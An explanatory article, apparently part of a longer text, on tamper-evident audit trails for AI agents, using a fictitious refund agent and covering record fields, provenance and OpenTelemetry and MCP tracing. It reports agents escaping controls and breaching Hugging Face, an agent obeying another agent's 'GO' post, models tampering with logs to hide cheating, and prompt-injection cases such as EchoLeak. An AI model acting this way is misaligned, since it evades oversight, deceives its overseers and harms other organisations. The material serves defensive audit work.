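# Tamper-evident logging and audit trails for AI systems

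## What an audit trail is and why AI systems need one

An audit trail is an ordered record of what happened in a system, detailed enough that someone who was not there can later check what was done and who authorised it. Banks use audit trails to record payments, and hospitals use them to record who opened which patient's file. For an AI system, the trail covers what the system received, what it produced and what it did. It matters most when the system takes actions such as moving money, changing a database or sending messages on somebody's behalf. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems.

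### Logs, event records and audit trails

A log is a running list that software writes of its own activity. Many logs exist for engineers, who search them for errors and slow spots and have little use for them afterwards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. Its security glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, including the accesses and operations in a given period. An *audit trail* must also be sufficient for a reader to reconstruct the sequence of events around a transaction, from its inception to its result. A record can therefore qualify as an audit log but fail as an audit trail, for example if it lacks a fact needed to resolve a disputed payment. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for card payments, uses the two terms as synonyms,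 but its definition also requires the trail to be independently verifiable, which is useful in disputes over money.

An audit trail consists of event records, each a structured entry about one step, such as a call to the model or an approval by a member of staff. A structured entry has named fields that a program can search, such as the time, the actor and the action, whereas a line in an ordinary log may be free text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) extends the trail to cover a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to the decision to release. It gives human decisions the same standing as technical events, so the trail records an approval or a waiver with its owner, reasons and scope. Someone investigating a single bad payment mainly needs the records of operation, plus any approvals in force at the time.

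Keeping an audit trail is hardest for agents. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reads a request, outputs a request for an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. Each request for an action, such as a database query or a payment, is a tool call. The model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, assembles its input, carries out the actions and returns the results. A run is everything the agent does on one task, from the first input to the last output.

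Suppose a retailer lets an agent handle refunds. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and may refund up to 200 euros on its own; a member of staff must approve anything larger. It completes 2,000 runs a day, each leaving 30 event records, which adds up to 60,000 records a day and nearly 22 million a year. Nobody reads these records. They go into a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources, searches them and raises alerts. One night, in a single run, the agent pays a customer 1,900 euros. The retailer now depends on that run's 30 records, 0.05 per cent of the day's total, to find out what happened.

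### Tamper-evident, immutable, complete

Three properties that people readily confuse determine how far the retailer can rely on those 30 records. Ojewale and colleagues, for instance, list "immutability" as a feature of a good trail and explain it as entries being "tamper evident or read only". Those are different guarantees, and an organisation obtains them by different means.

A record is tamper-evident if someone can detect afterwards that it was altered. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data and that changes if even one character of the data changes. Suppose an employee opens the record of the refund and changes 1,900 to 190. If the retailer had earlier given the record's hash to someone else, anyone who checks the altered record against that hash will find that they don't match. The person checking may not be able to tell what the record said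 before, because a hash does not prevent edits or restore the original.

Immutable storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a record, at least until a set date, so the employee's edit fails and the original survives. But an outsider who receives a copy of the records by email cannot tell from the copy whether it matches the stored original, and has to trust the retailer or whoever runs the storage. A careful operator therefore also lodges a hash of the records with a third party, so that the outsider can check the copy against it.

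A trail is complete if it contains every event that the system should have recorded, which is a separate property that neither hashes nor locked storage can ensure. If an engineer has given the agent a second route to the payment system that bypasses the recorder, the 1,900 euros leave no record, even though every hash still matches and the storage has blocked no changes. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a recorder with several layers of cryptographic protection, but they name completeness as an explicit non-goal because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it. Ojewale and colleagues similarly limit their claim, writing that a successful integrity check shows the timeline to be complete "relative to the stored log", whereas the retailer cares whether it is complete relative to what the agent did.

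TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs* advises chief information security officers to keep immutable records for compliance and complete ones for incident response. This division is sensible because a regulator worries that the company has tampered with its records, while an investigator dealing with an active intrusion worries more about what is missing from them.

### Why the question became pressing

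In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events in the attacker's activity but did not know which model had produced them. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, and the company disclosed its part on 21 July. One of its internal teams had noticed forbidden internet access and an agent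 using an improvised message board as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, though Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

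Hugging Face had plenty of evidence of what had happened but almost none of who was behind it. Any victim of an intrusion may have this problem. Other problems come from the way agents work, and would affect a retailer even if nobody attacked it.

AI systems need audit trails partly because a language model can respond differently to identical inputs. With most conventional software, an investigator who lacks a record can often rerun the program on the same data and get the same result. A language model usually picks each successive piece of text by a weighted random draw, and the operator's settings determine how varied the draws are, so the same customer message may lead to a refund on one run and a refusal on the next. The supplier may also have replaced the model in the meantime. Only a record made at the time can show what the system produced. Ojewale and colleagues describe an imagined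 bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was serving customers, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, who had approved the deployment and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. The researchers write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

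Agents also act with borrowed credentials. The refund agent pays with a key lent by the retailer's finance department, so in the payment company's log the 1,900 euros look exactly like a payment by a clerk who used the same key. The problem is worse when many agents share a credential. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal software service, by design. If a log records only the name of such a credential, a reader cannot tell which agent acted or for whom.

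AI agents also need audit trails because their runs can be long. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, and argue that these agents typically fail through a wrong sequence of actions, seldom through a single wrong answer. The same applies to the refund agent's shorter runs of 30 steps. Looking up an order, asking for approval and issuing a refund are each harmless on their own, but issuing the refund before the approval comes back is not, and only records that preserve the sequence of actions can expose it.

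The last difficulty, which has no close parallel in older business software, is that outside text can steer an agent, because the model receives both its instructions and its working material as text. A customer's message can contain a sentence that the model treats as an order, which security researchers call prompt injection. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a malicious instruction in a retrieved document passes through several steps of reasoning before it leads to a harmful tool call, so the cause and the damage are far apart in the log. In the July incident, a message did steer an agent, although it came from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that held back because its task did not extend to outside systems. A second agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the post as authorisation and carried on. A record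 of the action alone would omit where the supposed permission came from and the fact that the sender had no power to give it.

### Who might want to alter the record

Developers already have tools that record an agent's prompts and tool calls, mostly for debugging. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that these tools assume that the operator is cooperative, that the log's owner can change it, and that the same party writes and reads the records. Those assumptions are reasonable in debugging, where developers who falsified the log would only mislead themselves. An audit trail has to be reliable even when someone would benefit from falsifying it, whether that is an intruder, an insider, the operator or the agent.

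An intruder wants to hide how and when he got in and what he took. In the refund case, he might delete the customer message that carried his instruction, so that the payment looks like the model's mistake. The threat model in *Agent Flight Recorder* assumes an adversary who takes over the agent's machine at some point and can then edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different histories to different readers. Cryptography can protect what the system wrote before that point. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept a limit that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey set out in 1999: once a machine is fully compromised, no scheme of this kind can guarantee that new entries are true. An intruder who controls the recorder can make it write false entries that pass every check.

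The insider needs to change less. Perhaps an employee approved the 1,900 euros without reading the request, or raised the limit from 200 to 2,000 for a test and forgot to restore it, and now wants to change a name, a time or a single setting in the log. Changing one field among 60,000 records would probably go unnoticed, whereas deleting a whole day's log would attract attention. The insider may also be authorized to use the system, and may even administer the log, so a password on the storage offers little protection.

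The operator comes under suspicion as soon as there is a dispute. If the retailer is arguing with the customer, its payment company or the model's supplier about who bears the loss, it would like the trail to show that the 200-euro limit was in force, or that the supplier's model ignored it. The retailer is also the party most able to alter the trail, since it runs the software, the storage and the clock, and can rewrite all the records consistently before anyone asks to see them. Only something outside its control, such as a witness who holds an earlier hash, can then reveal the change. Even an honest retailer has reason to want this constraint, because an accurate record in its favour will persuade nobody if the retailer could have rewritten it undetected.

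The agent itself may also try to tamper with the record. OpenAI reports that the models in its investigation sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their own outputs or message logs to keep an automated grader from noticing that they had cheated. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors saw, and it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. This is mildly reassuring, although a successful attempt would have been harder to observe. A model doesn't have to be hostile to its operator to behave this way. If training rewards it for passing a check, it can learn to interfere with the evidence the check relies on. For a refund agent, that evidence might be the record of a skipped approval. The retailer's agent should therefore have no way to write to its own audit trail directly, and other software should record its actions.

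### What the investigator will ask

On the morning after the payment, someone at the retailer opens the records of that run and first has to establish what was done. The model only outputs a payment request, and other software makes the payment, so the amount requested and the amount that left the account are separate facts. Perhaps the request was for 190 euros and a fault in the harness changed the figure to 1,900.

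Next, the investigator will want to know whether a person approved the amount above 200 euros, where the agent's own permission ended, and if so, whether that person's screen showed the true amount. She will also want to know which model version was running, what its standing instructions were, and what the limit was at that hour, since it may have changed by morning. She will need the customer's message and the order data exactly as the model received them, in case either contained an instruction.

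Each answer requires a different repair. A programmer would need to fix a fault in the harness. A careless approval calls for a change in how staff work, a forgotten test setting calls for tighter control over configuration, and an instruction hidden in a message calls for a defence against prompt injection. If the retailer cannot tell these causes apart from the records, it will have to guess which repair to make, or make them all at once.

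The hardest question is why the agent did it. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail shows that events occurred in a certain order, but not that one caused another. In their hypothetical example, a bank with a full trail no longer has to reconstruct versions, settings and approvals from memory, but it still has to analyse the logs and interview its staff to learn why the customer got that advice.

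## What to record about each step

An investigator can use only what someone chose to record before anything went wrong. If the refund agent's records have no field for the spending limit, she cannot tell from the payment what the limit was that night. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for every action an agent takes, starting with what the model proposed and ending with who, if anyone, delegated the task. The table below uses fictitious values to show these fields for the step in which the retailer's agent paid out 1,900 euros. The first row identifies the record, and the last adds the model and its settings, which the eight fields leave out.

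| Field | Question | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Which step is this, and when did it happen? | Run 187 of 15 September 2026, record 24; 02:14:07 UTC; name of the recorder; hash of the separately stored content; hash of record 23 |
| Intent | What did the model ask for? | Tool "issue refund"; order 48213; 1,900.00 euros |
| Policy evaluation | Which rules did software apply, and with what verdict? | Rule "refund limit", policy version 41; limit 2,000.00 euros; verdict "allow" |
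| Human approval | Who authorised the action, and what did that person see? | No approval requested |
| Execution | What did software actually send? | Refund request to the payment company; 190,000 cents; finance department's key |
| Effects | What changed? | Payment company accepted, reference RF-77120; refunds on the order rose from 0 to 1,900.00 euros |
| Context provenance | What had the model read, and where did it come from? | Customer's message (record 1, with hash); order data (record 6, with hash); live system, not a test copy |
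| Code provenance | Which software was running? | Hashes of the harness, the refund tool and the packages they loaded |
| Delegation provenance | Did another agent ask for this, and with what authority? | No requesting agent |
| Model and settings | Which model answered, and under what instructions? | Model requested and model that replied; temperature 0.2; standing instructions, version 17 (with hash) |

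This record alone rules out some explanations. The model requested 1,900 euros, so no fault in the harness turned 190 into 1,900. No employee carelessly approved the payment either, because the software never requested approval. It compared the amount with a limit of 2,000 euros, ten times what the retailer believed the limit was. The investigator still doesn't know who raised the limit or why the model requested that amount.

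Absences are worth recording explicitly. If the approval field for a payment were blank, a reader of the log could not tell whether nobody had approved the payment or the recorder had failed to record an approval.

### Why the proposal and the execution are separate

The intent field holds the tool's name and arguments as the model produced them, and the execution field holds the exact command that the harness sent. The two agree for most refunds, but they can differ because the harness turns the model's request into the command. In the example, the harness converts euros into cents, and a bug in that conversion could multiply a payment by ten even though the model's request was correct. With both fields, an investigator can see whether a wrong figure was already in the model's request or the harness introduced it.

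A proposal doesn't always lead to exactly one execution. If the policy check refuses a payment, the record has a proposal and no execution, and a series of refused requests for 1,900 euros would be an early sign that someone was manipulating the agent. A harness that loses its connection may send the same refund twice. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite research in which a single approval led to several executions when agents retried a task or resumed after a crash. They propose recording with each action how many times the agent has already used the approval for it.

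The effects field holds the payment company's response and the change in the order's balance, because an exact copy of the command does not prove that money moved. The field excludes the agent's own account of the outcome, so if the agent wrote to the customer that it had refunded 190 euros, that sentence belongs in the record of the message.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave the model's reasoning out of the intent field. The form of the reasoning varies between suppliers and versions, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. The written reasoning may also not accurately reflect what drove the action.

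### Rules, approvals and sources

The policy field should record both the verdict and the version of the rules applied. "Allow" means little to an investigator who doesn't know that the limit was 2,000 euros. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues ask for the approver's identity, the time and the text on the approver's screen. In live systems, they also want a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. Without one, an approval for 190 euros could be attached to a payment of 1,900.

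*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when records omit approvals. The researchers checked recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public set of test tasks in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent, against five rules. Each rule required a matching approval or confirmation before certain risky actions, such as payments or deletions. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4 per cent of the successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of the harmless runs. The AgentDojo records contain no approvals, so a rule meant to catch unapproved payments flagged nearly every payment. AgentDojo is a research benchmark, and companies may keep better logs, but a retailer that omitted the approval field would get the same kind of false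 alarms.

Investigators use the context provenance field to trace an injected instruction, and attackers can try to falsify the field. Suppose the harness treats a bank account as genuine if the text before it describes it as coming from the order system. A customer can then write that description into a message. Kekatos and colleagues found that one planted line defeated such a naive check on 94 to 99 per cent of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each piece of information to the lookup that produced it prevented this evasion without making the check miss more attacks or flag more harmless runs. The harness should therefore fill in the source from its own record of which call returned the text, and ignore any origin stated in the text.

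The code field identifies the harness, the tools and the packages by their hashes. A hash is enough only if the retailer keeps a copy of every version it has run. Most retailers rent the model and cannot hash it, so it needs separate treatment. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is part of a widely used naming scheme for monitoring data, though this part is still in development. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that replied, which can differ if a supplier redirects a general name to a newer version.

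Delegation is absent from the refund run, but it matters when one agent hands work to another. The delegation field then holds the requesting agent's identity, the scope of the authority it passed on and the hash of the matching record in its own log. Bindschaedler and colleagues also want a signed token when the work passes between organisations.

There is no common list of fields yet. According to one draft at the IETF, the body that develops technical standards for the internet, auditability depends on linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, which is close to the scheme in the table. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, requires the agent's identity, the class of action, its outcome and a level of trust. Both are working documents, so a retailer that builds its records now will probably have to translate them later, which is easier if each fact has its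 own field.

### Decisions made before the run

The refund record gives a limit of 2,000 euros under policy version 41, but someone decided to create that version days or weeks before the run, perhaps for a test. A trail that records only agent actions leaves such decisions out. Ojewale and colleagues propose a longer trail that begins with the choice of model. That entry would hold the model's name and version, where the retailer obtained it, the licence terms, the uses the retailer intended and excluded, and the person responsible.

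If the retailer trains the model further on its own data (fine-tuning), it also records which version of the dataset it used and who permitted that use. Many companies never fine-tune a model and adapt it only through its instructions, tools and safety rules. Ojewale and colleagues want the same discipline for these, with a version number for each and an author and time recorded for every change. An evaluation record sets out what the retailer tested, on which cases, and which weaknesses it knew about at sign-off. The release record names the person who authorised deployment and gives the scope and conditions of that approval. An investigator can use it to check whether the agent was ever cleared to handle refunds at night without staff on duty.

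People's decisions get three separate types of record. An approval permits something, such as a wider release. A waiver permits a departure from a normal control, within a limit of time or scope. An attestation is a statement someone vouches for, such as that an evaluation was complete. Each record also refers to the supporting documents. If the employee who raised the refund limit had been required to file a waiver, the record would contain his name and the date when the limit should have returned to 200 euros.

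Records of configuration changes add almost nothing to the log, since the retailer might make a few changes a week, compared with 60,000 agent steps a day. Connecting them to the step records is harder, because both must use the same identifiers. If the refund record includes "policy version 41", the record of the policy change must include it too.

### What the model had in front of it

A log of tool calls records the agent's actions and little else, so it misses some important events in a run. Before each call to the model, the harness loads standing instructions and tool descriptions, recalls notes from earlier sessions, and shortens the conversation if it has grown too long. Shah and Kathrotia call these movements of information "state transfers" and distinguish eight kinds: taking in an observation, assembling the context, compacting it, writing to memory, consolidating memory, acting,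 rolling back, and delegating.

Compaction is the easiest to overlook. In a long exchange the harness may replace older messages with a summary that omits a restriction. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which the compaction methods examined kept an average of only 17 per cent of users' constraints. Suppose an employee wrote early in the conversation that the customer was due a refund for one damaged item only. An investigator who later reads the complete conversation will see that sentence and conclude that the model ignored it, although the model may not have received it at that step. Shah and Kathrotia propose recording which constraints and identifiers each compaction kept or dropped, along with a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it.

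When the harness assembles the context, it should record the hashes of the instruction files, tool descriptions and recalled notes it loads. Shah and Kathrotia also want a list matching each written rule to the software control that enforces it. They cite a study of instruction files for coding agents in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules had no such control. For example, the retailer's instructions may forbid refunds above the price of the order, but no program checks the refund against that price.

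Memory and delegation raise a similar problem because information can lose its source as it moves. A customer's claim that "the manager agreed to a full refund" might appear in a later session as fact. The cited research found that consolidation removed such qualifications in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The record of a memory entry should therefore include its source and how much authority that source had. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents' actions can be traced, adds fields for recovery, such as the checkpoint a system returned to and the repairs that followed.

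Shah and Kathrotia tested their scheme on 240 multi-step runs, 120 of which contained a planted fault. Tracing backwards through a log of tool calls alone identified the step that caused the failure in 16.7 per cent of the faulty runs. With the full set of transfer records, the figure was 98.3 per cent, but it fell to 48.3 per cent when they removed the links showing which text had come from which source. The records were designed to catch the kinds of fault that were planted, so the success rate would probably be lower in a live system. The drop without source links is more informative, because it shows that those links accounted for most of the improvement over tool-call logs.

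### What investigators ask for

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start from the possible causes of an incident and ask which information would confirm them. They sort causes into faults in how developers built the system, the conditions it was working in, and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about the agent's tools.

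The eight fields cover part of this, including the agent's actions, the results and the origin of outside information. The change records of Ojewale and colleagues cover much of the documentation. But Ezell and colleagues also want the full system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, the logs of each component of the harness, and settings such as temperature and random seeds, which help re-create the incident. For tools, they ask for the version, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use. For the refund, the state would include the order's balance before the payment, which is in the table's effects field.

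One of Bindschaedler and colleagues' eight fields records human approval, which has no entry in the information list in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The lists differ because they serve different purposes. A researcher trying to explain an agent's error may not need to know who approved a payment, but a retailer in a dispute over who bears the loss does.

The two conflict more directly on reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues list as useful for identifying every type of cause. A retailer can reconcile them by storing the reasoning with the model's other output, where the supplier permits it, and using the intent field only for the proposed action. The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, but it can still give an investigator something to check.

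### Full text, a summary or a hash

For every piece of text in a run, such as the customer's message, the retailer can store the text itself, a summary of it, or only its hash.

A typical hash takes up 32 bytes however long the message is, and it is enough to check a copy that the customer later produces. But an investigator cannot use hashes to find a hidden instruction she has never seen, or to search a day's messages for a suspicious phrase. Hashing also doesn't protect short, predictable values such as order numbers, because anyone can hash every possible value until one matches. For identifiers, Shah and Kathrotia suggest a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

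Summaries are small and searchable, but whoever writes one has to decide what matters before anyone knows what a later dispute will be about. For example, "Customer requests refund for damaged order" would be a fair summary of a message that ends with an instruction for the agent to pay ten times the price, but it omits that instruction. If a language model writes the summary, the instruction may influence that model too.

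An investigator can read what the agent read only if the full text was recorded. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose confidential data. The public notices describe the attack, but to find out why the assistant complied, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. However, keeping such text fills the audit store with customers' names, addresses and complaints, which the retailer has to protect from intruders and curious staff and may later have to erase.

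Current advice differs on what to record by default. Ezell and colleagues tell developers to store complete inputs and outputs, at least for an initial period. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another draft standard, likewise defines a format that includes the messages. Ojewale and colleagues instead favour metadata over raw text, and their trail holds hashes, redacted summaries and pointers to fuller logs kept under tighter control. OpenTelemetry makes messages and system instructions optional and warns that they may contain sensitive information. A developer who uses the default settings of a monitoring tool that follows these conventions may find after an incident that the tool recorded the model's name and the prompt's length but not the prompt.

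For an agent that pays out money, the retailer should keep the full text, but not in the event record. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the hash and basic facts, such as the time and the tool, in a small record, and keep the content in a separate store that the operator can encrypt. Most staff can then work with the records alone, and the few who may open the text can check it against its hash. If the retailer loses the text, it cannot reconstruct it from the hash.

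Text logs take up little storage. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests a record took 512 bytes, and Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524. At 512 bytes, the retailer's 60,000 records come to about 31 MB a day, or 11 GB a year. If each step also has 20 KB of content, roughly 3,000 words, the content adds 1.2 GB a day and nearly 440 GB a year, which would fit on a laptop. Much of this content repeats because the harness typically sends the same instructions with every model call, so the retailer can store each distinct text once and refer to it by its hash. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason for a business of this size to discard the text, and privacy is a much stronger one. Storage cost matters more for agents that work by looking at a screen, since Shah and Kathrotia estimate that full screenshots for a thousand transfers take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes.

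### Finding the right record

An investigator also has to find the record she needs among 60,000. To test whether separate fields help, Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in synthetic logs and compared queries on named fields with text searches of a plain log. They measured precision, the share of the returned records that answer the question.

The text search for the check that had evaluated a destructive command used general terms such as "guardrail" and returned 79 matches, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). When used to check whether another agent had delegated the action, it returned all 13 delegation events, of which one was correct (0.077). The queries on fields had a precision of 1.0 in both cases. They also recovered the whole chain of events behind the failure, which the text search could not do.

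These figures exaggerate the advantage a working investigator would notice. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, for failures they had planted, and nobody outside the team tried to solve a real incident. Their baseline was plain JSON, a common text format for data, rather than a mature audit system. They acknowledge that the result partly reflects the search software. The guardrail comparison was also uneven, because the structured query named the exact rule while the text search used general words. A text search for the rule's name might have done much better.

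The retailer has a simpler reason to want separate fields. On an ordinary day, the word "refund" appears in almost every run, so searching for it doesn't help. The investigator wants to find every payment above 200 euros that no person approved. A text search can't compare amounts or find missing approvals, but she can do both in a single query using the fields in the table.

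## Linking the steps of a run with tracing

The investigator searches for large refunds that nobody approved and finds record 24 of run 187. To explain it, she needs the run's other 29 records and will also want the entries that the order system and the payment service made in their own logs. She can't find those entries by run number, because the harness doesn't send that number to other systems. Distributed tracing solves this problem by having the first program to handle a request give it an identifier, which every program passes on when it calls another. Engineers developed the technique for websites where one click sets off calls to dozens of services, and it suits an agent's run just as well.

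### Traces and spans

A span describes one timed operation, such as a call to a model or a database query. It holds a name, a start time, an end time, an identifier and any further details the programmer adds, called attributes. Every span except the first also holds the identifier of its parent, the span of the operation that called it. A trace is the set of spans that share one trace identifier, and monitoring software uses the parent identifiers to arrange them as a tree. Here is part of the tree for run 187, with fictitious times and without the steps between the order lookup and the refund request.

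```
invoke_agent refund-agent                  02:13:41   31.2 s
├─ chat (model asks for the order)         02:13:42    2.1 s
├─ execute_tool look_up_order              02:13:44    0.4 s
│  └─ order system: read order             02:13:44    0.2 s
├─ chat (model asks for a refund)          02:14:04    2.8 s
├─ execute_tool issue_refund               02:14:07    1.3 s
│  ├─ policy check: refund limit           02:14:07    0.01 s
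│  └─ payment service: send refund         02:14:07    1.2 s
└─ chat (model writes to the customer)     02:14:09    3.0 s
```

The spans do not match the 30 event records one to one. Record 24 covers the whole refund step, which takes up three spans here, and the customer's message has a record but no span.

The policy check and the payment have the same parent, so both belong to the same refund call. If a payment span sat directly under the agent's span with no policy check beside it, the investigator would suspect that the agent had a way to bypass the check. Parent identifiers don't depend on clocks. If the order system's clock runs a second slow, its span will seem to start before the call that caused it, but it will still appear under that call. Spans with the same parent are ordered by their timestamps, so one machine should time both the policy check and the payment.

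The tree records which operation called which, but not how one text influenced another. The three model calls are siblings, and no parent identifier connects a hidden instruction in the customer's message to the refund request 22 seconds later. The investigator needs the recorded links between texts and their sources to trace that connection.

### How the identifiers travel

Programs made by different companies can share a trace only if they agree on where to put the identifiers. The web standards body W3C settled this for HTTP, the protocol that most services use to call each other. W3C's *Trace Context* (2019) defines standard headers for the purpose, and W3C has since published the specification as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard. The main header is `traceparent`. For the call to the order system it might read:

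```
00-4c1f9a2e7b3d48e6a05c7d1284f6e93b-91d3e05fa7c2486b-01
```

The four fields are the version, the trace identifier, the parent identifier and a set of flags. According to HexDocs' *Otel.Propagator.TextMap.TraceContext*, the trace identifier has 32 hexadecimal digits (16 bytes) and the parent identifier has 16 (8 bytes). The harness sends the identifier of its current span as the parent identifier. The order system reads the header, opens a span with a new identifier and records the harness's span as the parent. If it then queries a database, it sends the same trace identifier, with its own span's identifier as the parent identifier. As http.dev explains, the trace identifier therefore stays constant while the parent identifier changes at each hop.

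The flags control sampling, which means keeping only some traces. A final 01 means the caller is recording this trace, and 00 means it is not. Later services usually follow the flag, so the retailer keeps or drops the whole trace.

The header doesn't prove who wrote it. An outside program can copy a trace identifier it has seen, or set the flag to 00 hoping that the retailer will record nothing. A company that wants evidence should start its own trace when a request arrives from outside, and store the incoming header as a claim by the sender.

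### OpenTelemetry's names for an agent's steps

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies libraries for creating spans and a common format for sending them to monitoring products. One team may still call a field "model" while another calls it "engine", so the project's semantic conventions standardize the names. A working group began developing the conventions for generative AI in April 2024, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). These conventions cover the following operations, among others.

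| Span | What it covers | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One call to a model | Supplier; model requested and model that replied; temperature; number of tokens (pieces of text) in and out; why the model stopped; the supplier's identifier for the response |
| `invoke_agent` | One task given to an agent | The agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier |
| `execute_tool` | The harness running a tool | Tool's name and type; identifier of the tool call |
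| `tools/call` | A request to a separate tool server | Protocol version; method; tool's name; request identifier |

The recorded supplier name may be wrong. Many companies offer models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, and according to OpenTelemetry, the field holds the recording library's best guess. The response identifier is more useful in a dispute, because the retailer can quote it when asking the supplier about a particular answer.

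By default, the conventions leave out prompts, outputs, and tools' arguments and results. The span for the refund would therefore show that the tool `issue_refund` ran for 1.3 seconds without an error, but it would omit the order number and the 1,900 euros. Developers can choose to record this text in the span, but Greptime points out that anyone with access to the traces can then read it. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and putting only a reference to it in the span.

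The listed operations don't include policy checks or human approval, the two steps that matter most in the refund case, so the retailer has to define those spans itself. It may have to create others by hand too, because software has to create each span and automatic recording often misses tools a company wrote for its own use. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes adding software that creates spans to each new agent framework as substantial engineering work. The project is testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of it, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Some suppliers now do part of the work. Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its platform, including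 those of agents it hosts.

The GenAI conventions have no stable version. Version 1.41 of OpenTelemetry's general conventions, current in May 2026, still contained them. In June the project moved them to their own repository, and version 1.42.0 of the general conventions marks the old definitions as moved. As of 21 August 2026, the new repository had no official release and was labelled "Development", according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. On 8 October Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, still described the GenAI conventions as unstable.

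Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing libraries to keep the older format as the default. Two agents in one company may therefore use different names for the same fact, and a search on the new name will miss one agent's runs without reporting an error. Fngi advises teams to treat attribute names as a versioned contract, convert them to one form on export and check regularly that nothing is missing. For an audit trail that has to stay readable for years, the retailer should choose its own field names and record which version of the conventions each span followed.

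### Tool servers

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model's harness to separate programs called tool servers. For a while, the agent and the tool server produced separate traces with nothing to connect them. An HTTP header can't always connect them, because a harness may communicate with a tool server on the same machine through a plain text channel that has no headers.

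The solution was to put the identifiers in the message itself. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request has a `_meta` field for accompanying information, and a proposal the MCP project has since accepted fixes the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` within it. If one developer wrote `traceparent` and another put the protocol's name in front of it, each program would ignore the other's identifier and the trace would break again. According to the release notes for the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a trace can now run from the host application through the tool server to whatever that server calls, and appear as a single tree. The host application and the tool server each make a span for every call, so an investigator who counts refunds by their `tools/call` spans will get twice the true number unless she counts only one side's spans.

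The same version removes the session identifier that linked the calls made over one connection, so the trace identifier matters more. A tool server that needs confirmation now asks for it in its reply and closes the request. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached, and a different copy of the server may handle it. If a connection breaks, the client must resend the request under a new request identifier, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. One refund can therefore appear as two or three calls with different request identifiers on different machines, and the shared trace identifier shows that they belong to one run. The investigator still needs the payment company's references to establish whether money moved more than once.

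Toolkit support is uneven. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds the identifiers to outgoing tool calls. With version 1.x of the MCP package for Python, it can read them on the server side only if the tool server runs in the same process as the agent, and it must modify private parts of the package to do so. Version 2.x passes the identifiers on without such changes.

### When a run loses its identifier

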